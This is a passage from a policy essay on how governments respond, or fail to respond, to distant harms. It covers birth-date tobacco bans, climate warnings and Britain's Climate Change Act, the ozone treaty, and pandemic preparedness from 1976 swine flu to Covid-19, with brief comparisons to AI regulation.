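A government can also avoid conflict with current smokers by exempting them from a ban. A birth-date ban makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born after a set date, so the minimum age rises by one year every year. According to *UK policymaker and expert perspectives on the smoke-free generation policy*, supporters expect the ban to reduce smoking beyond its direct effect, because as smoking becomes rarer among young people, fewer of them will have friends who encourage them to start.

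New Zealand passed such a law in December 2022 for people born in 2009 or later. The package would also have cut the nicotine in cigarettes and reduced the number of shops allowed to sell them from 6,000 to 600. *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities* cites modelling that predicted the package would prevent more than 8,000 deaths over 20 years. Labour lost power in late 2023, and the new coalition repealed the measures on 28 February 2024, before any had started.

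The incoming finance minister, Nicola Willis, said that revenue from cigarette sales would go towards tax cuts, according to The Irish Times' *New Zealand scraps world-first smoking generation ban to fund tax cuts* (2023). She also said that the two smaller coalition parties were "insistent" on repeal, The Examination reports. Repealing the birth-date ban could have provided little of that money, because everyone it covered was 15 or younger and already too young to buy cigarettes. The ban would not have reduced legal sales until 2027. The cuts in nicotine and in the number of shops would have reduced revenue much sooner, and the government repealed the ban along with them.

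Britain's law has come further. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed it in October 2023, and the bill lapsed when Sunak called an election the next summer. The new Labour government revived it, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026, almost a thousand days after the announcement, according to a tobacco executive's article, *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (Nixon, 2026). Because both main parties supported it, the law survived a change of government, unlike New Zealand's.

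From 1 January 2027 it will be an offence to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). The oldest of them turn 18 that day, so nobody loses an existing right to buy tobacco. None of them was an adult when parliament voted, and only about one adult in ten still smokes.

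The benefits are equally distant. *New year, new smokefree future*, a statement by the campaign group ASH, cites an estimate that the law will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. Smoking now kills about that many people in England every two and a half years. The next general election must come by summer 2029, when the oldest people under the ban will be 20. A new government could repeal the ban with little immediate harm to anyone.

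### How far AI resembles tobacco

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI to the tobacco industry's old tactic. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. But people also ask for evidence in good faith, and researchers had already supplied evidence of tobacco's harm by 1965, while the gravest AI dangers have no deaths to count. The paper's practical proposal still holds, because governments would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and disclose risks.

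The companies have also behaved differently. Tobacco executives denied a harm that their own researchers had found, while Anthropic warned investors that its technology might threaten humanity. Much of the disagreement about AI, such as the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, resembles Fisher's sincere doubts more than John Hill's strategy.

Cigarettes are a single product that does its users little good, so one label or age limit can cover them all. A rule on AI, however, may affect software that reads medical scans as well as a system that writes malicious code. AI laws can still copy the exemption for current smokers by covering only models more powerful than those already on sale.

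The argument about harm to others fits AI better than it first fitted tobacco. Loss of control would endanger people who had never used an AI system, so nobody needs to wait for a study like Hirayama's to make the argument, although people can't sense this danger as they can smell smoke in a room. AI warnings could also appeal to concern for children, and the 2009 Act is evidence that this concern can lead to powers over the whole product. But 14 years passed between Kessler's first speeches about children and that Act, nearly five times the period in which Christiano fears an AI takeover.

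## Climate: long lead times, deadlines and a law that binds later governments

In November 1965, scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide without being able to name anyone it had hurt, whereas the doctors who first warned governments about smoking could already count deaths from it. In an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), the scientists wrote that burning coal, oil and gas would raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by close to 25% by 2000. They thought this might be enough to change the climate markedly, but could not yet say how or by how much.

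### Three warnings and what followed

The year 2000 was eight presidential elections away. Johnson (1965) responded to the panel by promising to give high priority to finding more and better scientists and engineers to work on pollution. This was close to what it had asked for. According to *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (Physics Today, 2015), the panel wanted more monitoring and research, and suggested exploring whether reflective particles spread over the oceans could cool the planet. It did not suggest burning less fuel. According to the Bay Planning Coalition (2015), carbon dioxide had risen by 15.5% by 2000, near the bottom of the panel's range of 14 to 30%.

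Politicians of that era acted much faster on pollution that voters could see. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the Nixon administration created the Environmental Protection Agency. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026) traces the agency's funding to public concern about filthy rivers and choking city air, and notes that the agency had little money for research on global warming.

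The second warning reached Jimmy Carter's White House in 1979. Government science advisers had already written a report predicting catastrophic warming. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of Nathaniel Rich's history *Losing Earth*, it circulated widely among federal agencies, but nobody acted on it. An environmental lobbyist, Rafe Pomerance, and a geophysicist, Gordon MacDonald, then took it to officials and journalists until Carter's science office asked the meteorologist Jule Charney to check it. Charney's panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to the panel's report included the warning that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

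Carter faced an oil shortage and an election in about a year. In June 1980 he signed a law to subsidise synthetic fuels, including fuel made from coal, which releases more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. The law also ordered another study of carbon dioxide, which came out in 1983, under Ronald Reagan, and recommended research before any change in energy policy. Rich reports that government scientists at the start of the 1980s expected conclusive evidence of warming only by the end of the decade, when it would be too late to avoid disaster. Waiting for that evidence would have taken two presidential terms.

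In June 1988, during a heatwave and a drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not natural. Hansen was describing a present harm, in an election year. That summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". But his administration resisted binding limits on emissions, and the climate treaty he signed in 1992, five months before the next election, contained none. In 2022 Democrats passed a substantial law to cut emissions, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its subsidies.

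The usual response to each warning was a study. A president can order one in a week at almost no cost, and the results will often go to a successor. Weaver would see this as a way to avoid blame. Studies also suit opponents of action who are content to wait for more research. Casper and colleagues quote the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

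### Why ozone took thirteen years

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. They warned that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, though nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

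The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and then progress stalled. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop using CFCs almost completely by 1996.

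Ozone also had a long lead time. Scientists now expect the layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066, so Reagan, who supported the treaty, could expect no credit for the result. But acting on ozone cost far less than acting on climate. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants, some of them cheaper, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In the worked example, the official with a four-year horizon would not pay 10 to guard against a 2% yearly danger, but would pay 7.

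Governments also had few companies to deal with. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 it backed international limits, which would create a market for replacements. But it had no cheap replacement ready for refrigerators. It had shelved much of its research around 1980, when regulation looked less likely, and resumed it as regulation came closer. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of regulation, not just good luck.

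The hole over Antarctica gave the public a picture of the damage, but diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The diplomats already had a framework to build on, a general convention on protecting ozone that governments had signed in Vienna two months before the British paper appeared. Casper and colleagues, citing the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, count ozone among the cases in which industry promoted biased science, so such campaigns cannot by themselves explain why climate took so much longer.

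### How a range became "12 years"

Campaigners have tried to make the harm of climate change feel nearer by putting a date on it. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces where the best-known date came from. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". From the mid-1990s many people took it to mean 2°C of warming, and the 2015 Paris Agreement added a 1.5°C target. Researchers then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. Dividing the amount that can still be emitted by a year's emissions gives the number of years until the limit is reached at that rate.

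In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that the world could emit about 420 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. That budget would last ten years at the prevailing rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, or twenty if emissions halved at once.

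The IPCC also estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, then 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the same rate. The Guardian's headline said the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. It left out the rest of the range and presented crossing a temperature limit as a catastrophe.

Asayama and colleagues think such deadlines do harm. Politicians who are about to miss one have a motive to extend it, for example by letting temperatures temporarily overshoot the target or by artificially blocking sunlight. Declaring an emergency can also serve people who want more authoritarian government. The paper's most serious objection is that the effects of climate change are mostly slow and intermittent, so when 2030 arrives without a collapse, people may stop believing climate scientists. Asayama and colleagues also think deadline messages mainly alarm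 people who are already worried and alienate the rest. They wanted the IPCC to challenge these messages publicly.

Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The IPCC found that keeping warming to about 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. That year was defensible as a deadline for action, but not as a date for disaster.

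The difference matters when the date passes. In June 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to act. If emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, they warned, the Paris goals would become almost unattainable. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what came next when the three years ran out. Emissions dipped that year because of the pandemic and were soon back above their earlier level. Nothing visible happened in July 2020 that could have proved the seven right or wrong, and a listener who had expected a disaster could easily have dismissed their warning as a false alarm.

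Asayama and colleagues predicted a loss of trust but did not measure one. Temperatures have not contradicted the warming forecast so far, since 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, although the IPCC's limit refers to an average over decades. Climate has lost ground in British politics, but in *Cop out?*, Paul (2026) attributes this to the cost of living. Critics of the deadline should also count its results. It helped set off school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency, and in June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report, Britain made net zero emissions by 2050 its legal target.

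An AI forecast can lose its range in the same way. A busy legislator may remember the three years in Christiano's forecast but forget that it gave a probability, and will then feel misled in the fourth year.

### Fires, floods and votes

A disaster might move people more than any date. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Hazlett and Mildenberger studied votes on four environmental measures in three Californian elections. Each measure would have cost somebody money. One, in 2006, proposed taxing the state's oil producers to fund $4 billion of clean energy spending. Like Healy and Malhotra, they compared each place with itself over time.

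In places within 5 kilometres of a wildfire in the previous two years, support for the measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher. The effect faded to almost nothing by 15 kilometres. It came mostly from Democratic areas, and strongly Republican areas barely changed. Few people live that close to a fire. If 5% of the state's voters did, the statewide result would move by about a quarter of a point.

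Studies disagree about whether disasters bring political parties together. According to Political Science Now, Arias and Blair found that severe disasters can briefly win support from both sides. *Climate Change Beliefs* instead reports that the same disaster raised concern among American liberals and lowered it among conservatives, widening the gap between them by 11 to 17%. The paper also found conflicting media coverage after disasters, which may help explain this divide. Baccini and Leemann (2021) found that local disasters raised support for climate measures in Swiss referendums, but that the effect had disappeared after ten months.

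In July 2021, two months before a federal election, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, a post on the Journal of Politics blog, describes a study that drew on a survey of more than 600,000 Germans. Voters wanted disaster relief over climate action, and American voters had also wanted relief in Healy and Malhotra's data.

Politicians responded even less. *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention* (Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues, 2024) examined 260,000 press releases from, according to LSE, 68 parties in nine European countries. Only Green parties wrote more about the environment after fatal storms, floods, fires or extreme temperatures.

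Government policy was just as steady. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, looked for new measures to cut emissions after temperature shocks and natural disasters between 1990 and 2018, and found no effect. Rowan allowed three years after each event, which is short for a law, but found no increase even in things governments can do quickly, such as paying out climate finance. Rowan did not measure whether disasters strengthened protest groups, and suggests in *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022) that this could be the missing step between disasters and new policy.

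Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether disasters lead countries to prepare better for future ones. They used the scores from 1 to 5 that governments in 85 countries gave themselves for carrying out 22 agreed tasks. About three-quarters of the countries improved between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, but those that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. Governments may overrate their own work, but that would hide an effect only if badly hit countries overrated themselves less than others did. The average also hides some sharp differences. Chile and Japan had both been hit unusually hard, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

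Two studies did find groups of countries that respond. Gazmararian and Milner, in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2025), covered 155 countries and found that only governments facing the greatest future climate damage passed laws to cut emissions after disasters. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes research by Lauri Peterson in which highly functioning democracies responded and others mostly did not. The two groups differ, since many of the strongest democracies are cool, rich countries that expect less damage. These results need repeating, because when the average effect is near zero, researchers who divide the countries in enough ways will sometimes find a group whose apparent response is due to chance.

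### Britain's attempt to bind its successors

The British Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, during a financial crisis. Carbon Brief reports that the Labour government agreed to legislate only under heavy pressure, some of it from the Conservative leader, David Cameron. Cameron had made the environment part of changing his party's image, and the Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025) mentions that he had hugged a husky in the Arctic. Each party feared looking less green than the other, and this competition kept the policy window open.

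The Act sets a target for 2050 and divides the years before it into five-year carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions. The government must set each budget about twelve years before it starts. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a level. The government may choose a different one, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains, but it must give its reasons, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget. The Committee reports every year on whether the country is on course, and ministers must respond.

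In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed the seventh budget, which allows 535 million tonnes of emissions between 2038 and 2042, about 87% below the 1990 level. At least two general elections will take place before it begins, so the ministers who set it will bear almost none of the burden of meeting it, which makes a strict limit easier to vote for. Ministers in the 2030s will inherit that burden, and they will also face a critical report every year and possibly a court case. The harm from climate change is decades away, but under the Act ministers in effect face embarrassment within months, which is within any minister's decision horizon.

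The law has constrained later governments to some extent. When the Treasury pressed for a looser fourth budget, the Committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify one, and in 2014 the government left the budget alone. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. But the budgets limit only total emissions and leave the choice of measures to ministers, so in 2023 Rishi Sunak could postpone the ban on new petrol cars by five years without altering any budget.

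Whether the Act cut emissions is harder to say, because we can't observe what Britain would have emitted without it. Emissions fell by about a fifth between 1990 and 2008, and by more than two-fifths between 2008 and 2024. Britain met its first three budgets, but the Committee attributed much of the margin to the recession and to changes in accounting. Wind power also became much cheaper worldwide. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) interviewed people who had worked with the Act. The interviewees credited it with better political debate and faster progress, especially in electricity, but many of them had a professional stake in its success.

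In 2021 the Commons passed the sixth budget without a full debate. Five years later the consensus had gone, as comparing the October 2008 vote on the Act with the June 2026 vote on the seventh budget shows.

| Party | MPs for the Act, 2008 | MPs for the seventh budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 263 | 264 |
| Conservative | 131 (5 against) | 0 (85 against) |
| Liberal Democrat | 52 | 50 |
| Reform UK | Did not exist | 0 (6 against) |
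| All MPs | 465 | 329 (93 against) |

The 2026 figures come from TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Commons vote took place on the hottest June day on record in Britain. The climate minister, Katie White, told MPs to step outside if they thought climate change was a problem for tomorrow, and warned against leaving hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation" (Westminster Brief, 2026). No Conservative or Reform MP voted with her. The day before, the Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion that expressed regret about the budget but did not block it (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

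The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act. Their *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that it forces ministers into policies that raise energy bills and drive out industry, while global emissions keep rising. It proposes a strategy that puts cheap energy first. Ward, of the London School of Economics, objects that the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, offered no analysis to support the decision. Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) calls a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero. An individual member has already introduced a repeal bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026), though bills from individual members rarely become law.

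A British parliament cannot bind the next one, so a simple majority after the next election could end the whole system. But under the Act, a party that wants to abandon the targets has to say so publicly and defend the decision, and no leader of a major party did so for 17 years.

### Timing, parties and AI

The Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989, three years and eight months after the ozone hole was reported in May 1985, even though the measures were cheap, there were few producers and a convention had already been signed. That is longer than Christiano's three years, so governments that wait for a warning shot before drafting an AI agreement will probably finish too late. Carbon budgets set twelve years ahead are no use on that timescale either, but an independent body whose yearly findings ministers must answer could start work within months.

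The evidence on disasters applies less well to AI, because the parties had already taken sides on climate. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat. The gap on AI was 24 points in YouGov's September 2026 poll, which worded the question differently. An AI incident might move Republicans in a way that wildfires did not, or it might give the parties a reason to take sides, as climate disasters seem to have done. We cannot tell from studies of climate opinion which would happen.

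AI is more like ozone than climate in that only a few companies matter. But DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for the product it gave up. An AI company that stops building stronger models can keep selling its existing ones, but nobody yet knows how long customers would keep buying them once a rival released something better.

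## Pandemics: acting too early, acting too late

Diplomats had years to negotiate over ozone, but a new virus can cross the world while officials are still checking whether it is dangerous. Governments therefore have to act on early signs that may mean nothing. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. According to Britain's public inquiry, the country locked down a week too late in 2020, and about 23,000 more people died in England's first wave as a result.

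### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed as many as 50 million people in 1918. More than 200 had caught it from one another, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. David Sencer headed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and Donald Millar ran its vaccination programme, so both were defending their own record.

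In earlier pandemics, vaccines had come too late. This outbreak came months before the flu season, which left time to make a vaccine, but only if officials decided quickly. Manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished making the next season's vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters, and then they could not have restarted production for several months.

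On 13 March the health secretary received a memo with four options, ranging from leaving matters to the market to vaccinating everybody. Sencer recommended the last. The memo argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The CDC had compared the threat to the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but one of the secretary's staff wrote to the White House about the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, then announced the programme at a press conference with both men beside him.

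Ford faced an election in about seven months. If the epidemic came, it would probably come that autumn, around polling day, and a vaccine could be ready by then. His decision horizon therefore favoured action, unlike those of the ministers who first heard warnings about smoking or carbon dioxide.

One of the CDC's outside advisers wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Sencer and his colleagues feared that flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. The programme's eventual pace supports their concern, since it reached about a fifth of the population in ten weeks and at that rate would have needed most of a year to reach everyone. But they could have vaccinated the people at highest risk and stored the remaining doses.

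The vaccination program ran into trouble over liability before the first injection. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed compensating anyone harmed by a recommended vaccine, and someone in the Surgeon General's office had sent the proposal back marked "This is not a problem." That summer the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took on their legal liability. Klein recounts for the History Channel that Congress agreed after a mysterious illness killed 34 people linked to a Philadelphia hotel, because swine flu was at first the suspected cause. Sencer and Millar think this protection for the companies convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

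Ford was vaccinated on 14 October, less than three weeks before he lost the election. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government halted the programme on 16 December. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or some 450 cases among 45 million people. In February 1977 the new administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

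The original decision was better than its reputation. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives in an epidemic like the one in 1957, which killed roughly 116,000 Americans. If about 5% of the Guillain-Barré patients died, the programme caused about 25 deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccinating was worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above 1 in 2,000. In March, when a new virus was passing between people, any reasonable estimate of that chance was far higher.

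By October, eight months had passed without anyone finding the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, and a pandemic had become much less likely, but the plan had hardly changed. Sencer and Millar concede that the programme was harder to modify or stop because it was a presidential initiative. A trigger commitment, such as a promise in March to vaccinate healthy adults only after a second outbreak, might have helped.

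According to a passage quoted in Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the episode set off a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. Officials could also conclude that caution might hurt their careers, since Sencer lost his job within a year of recommending the cautious course, whereas officials who ignore a danger have often left their posts before it arrives.

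### H1N1, 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 flu pandemic in June 2009. Most people who caught the virus had mild illness, and governments were left with vaccine they did not need. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and national governments of overstating the danger, and medical journalists reported that some of WHO's flu advisers had done paid work for drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that companies had influenced the decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

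Part of the quarrel was over the word "pandemic", which WHO defined by how widely a virus had spread but many people took to mean that the virus was unusually deadly. The count of about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths also misled people, since researchers estimated in 2012 that between 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the first year. Even the higher figure is within the range of an ordinary flu season, although far more of the dead were under 65. The warning was right about the spread but too pessimistic about the severity.

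The episode harmed Britain more through complacency than disbelief. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the mild pandemic had lulled governments into "a false sense of security". An official review in 2010 had called the British response proportionate and effective, but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Officials remembered the praise, and when they rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, they relied on memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

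### Warnings before Covid-19

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people. Its report, *A World at Risk* (2019), named no date for the pandemic, but it set deadlines in September 2020 for seven kinds of preparation. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of Covid-19 cases about nine months before those deadlines.

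A month before that warning, American officials had rehearsed their response to such a pandemic. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a four-day exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new flu strain made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000, according to NPR. The health department found that it had no means of directing other departments and lacked the more than $10 billion it would need at once. The country also could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccine.

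The cover message for these findings is dated 9 December 2019, and officials were to share the document only with people who needed to know. Congress approved its first emergency money for Covid-19, about $8.3 billion, on 5 March 2020. By then other countries were competing with the United States for masks, as predicted in the exercise.

The White House had also closed its pandemic office. The Obama administration had created a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council after the West African Ebola epidemic, and in May 2018 the Trump administration merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The office's former head argued that the merger slowed the response to Covid-19, while an official who later ran the merged team replied that the work and most of the staff had continued. During the exercise, two agencies sent separate briefings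 to the White House, and participants did not know which was official. An office devoted to pandemics might have prevented that, but the directive that left the health department without authority over other departments dated from 2016, when the office still existed.

Information was not the main thing missing in January 2020. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that the agencies it interviewed had learned of the virus from public reports. News reports that month showed China rapidly building a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan.

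Britain had rehearsed twice in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and ended with 12 actions, including a paper on how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it never completed some of them, including the paper. Exercise Cygnus, in October, involved more than 950 people and simulated a flu pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. It concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

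Ministers responded by creating a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, because officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Hallett doubts that the board would have finished on time even without the interruption. Two ministers told the inquiry that the Brexit work had helped, since it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and better knowledge of medical supplies.

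Officials stopped preparing for a pandemic, which had no date, to prepare for a no-deal exit, which was set first for 29 March 2019 and later for 31 October. The pandemic came, but the no-deal exit never happened. Putting the risk with a deadline first was reasonable, and it is common. The inquiry heard of at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which the Cabinet Office had put other work aside.

Secrecy also protected the people who did nothing, because a warning that stays inside a department cannot embarrass anyone there. The body that represents English and Welsh councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and did not hear of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about quarantine would have changed councils' plans.

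### The cost of a week

Hallett, the chair of the Covid inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on its second report, *Module 2 Report*. According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month, and activity slowed during the school half-term holiday. The government advised people to limit contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

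The inquiry estimates from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, from about 48,000 to about 25,000. The estimate leaves out later deaths. Some of the people whom an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus in the autumn, before there was a vaccine, unless the government had used the extra time to build up testing.

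According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, earlier restrictions, introduced while cases were few, might also have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The measure in the worked example always costs 10, but in an epidemic a leader who delays to avoid an unpopular measure may end up imposing a much harsher one.

Uncertainty cannot explain England's response that autumn. Ministers had better data and explicit warnings of a second wave, yet they again imposed weak restrictions and then a lockdown in November. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The inquiry published these findings in November 2025, more than three years after Johnson left office, and the UK government (2026) responded the following March. An inquiry can teach later governments, but blame that comes this late falls outside the horizon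 of the leader making the decision.

### Panic and neglect in the budget

The monitoring board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during a serious threat and forget them afterwards. American budgets show the pattern. Congress has voted large sums after each alarm:

| Alarm | Emergency money from Congress | When Congress approved it |
|---|---|---|
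| Bird flu | About $6 billion | December 2005 and June 2006, before any pandemic |
| H1N1 | About $7.7 billion | June 2009, two months after the first American cases |
| Ebola | About $5.4 billion | December 2014, four months after WHO declared an emergency |
| Zika | About $1.1 billion | September 2016, seven months after the president asked |
| Covid-19, first law only | About $8.3 billion | March 2020, five weeks after WHO declared an emergency |

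The CDC's regular budget stayed roughly flat between these alarms. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the agency's core funding at roughly $6.5 to $8 billion a year from 2011 to 2021, without adjusting for inflation. Prices rose by about a fifth over that decade, so a flat budget bought about a sixth less by the end. Funding rose in 2022 and 2023, then fell slightly in 2024 and 2026.

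The main federal grant for preparing state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of half after inflation. Congress had voted the 2002 amount during the panic in the months after the anthrax letters.

Spending may fall after an outbreak because a government buys most vaccine only once. Funding for standing programmes is a fairer test of neglect, since these programmes pay for laboratories and trained staff that take years to build. Both parties share responsibility for the neglect. A Senate committee report quoted by CBS News blamed insufficient funding "across multiple administrations". Voters reward relief more than prevention, which gives presidents little reason to change.

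Preparing for an epidemic costs little compared with the losses from one. The monitoring board wanted governments to keep WHO's emergency fund at $100 million a year, and put the losses from the West African Ebola epidemic at $53 billion, enough to pay for that fund for 530 years. Full preparation would cost much more than the emergency fund. In July 2026 federal officials estimated that the United States needed an additional $66.9 billion by 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). Agencies tend to overestimate their own needs, but even half that sum would be almost $7 billion a year, nearly as much as the CDC's core budget in the 2010s.

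### What outlasted the panic

George W. Bush announced a national strategy against pandemic flu in November 2005 and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. No pandemic had begun, but bird flu was killing people in Asia, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how much looking unprepared can hurt a president. Bush was in the first year of a second term and could not run again. In 2006 Congress passed a preparedness law that created an assistant secretary in the health department, whose office ran the Crimson Contagion exercise 13 years later.

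The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases too rare to interest drug companies. Four governments, two foundations and the World Economic Forum founded it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic. It began with Lassa fever, MERS and the Nipah virus. On 23 January 2020 it announced money for three Covid-19 vaccine projects, including Moderna's. Britain's readiness board met the same day for the first time since November.

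| Arrangement | Money committed in advance | Mandate of its own | Use in ordinary years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preparedness office, 2006 | Yearly budget and long contracts | Yes, by statute | Hurricanes and small outbreaks | Still awarding grants in 2025 |
| CEPI, 2017 | Pledges over several years | Yes, independent | Vaccines for rarer diseases | Paying for Covid-19 vaccines by January 2020 |
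| White House directorate | None of its own | No, a president could close it | Coordination | Closed in 2018 |
| UK readiness board, 2017 | None of its own | No, it reported to a committee that stopped meeting | None | Idle for a year |

Four cases chosen with the outcome known can suggest a pattern but can't prove it. South Korea also fits the pattern. After the 2015 MERS outbreak, it built spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories. It used these improved defences to contain a second MERS importation in 2018, and it was testing for Covid-19 early in 2020.

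An arrangement can survive and still be underfunded or prepare for the wrong threat. CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion in early 2022, during the pandemic, and received pledges of about $1.5 billion. Funding under the 2006 law expired in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed the law by January 2024, according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024). Most of the American and British planning was for flu, and Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

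WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. It cannot take effect until countries agree on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses and the products companies make from them. Without that annex, a country that finds a new virus may give away its genetic sequence and then be among the last to get the vaccine.

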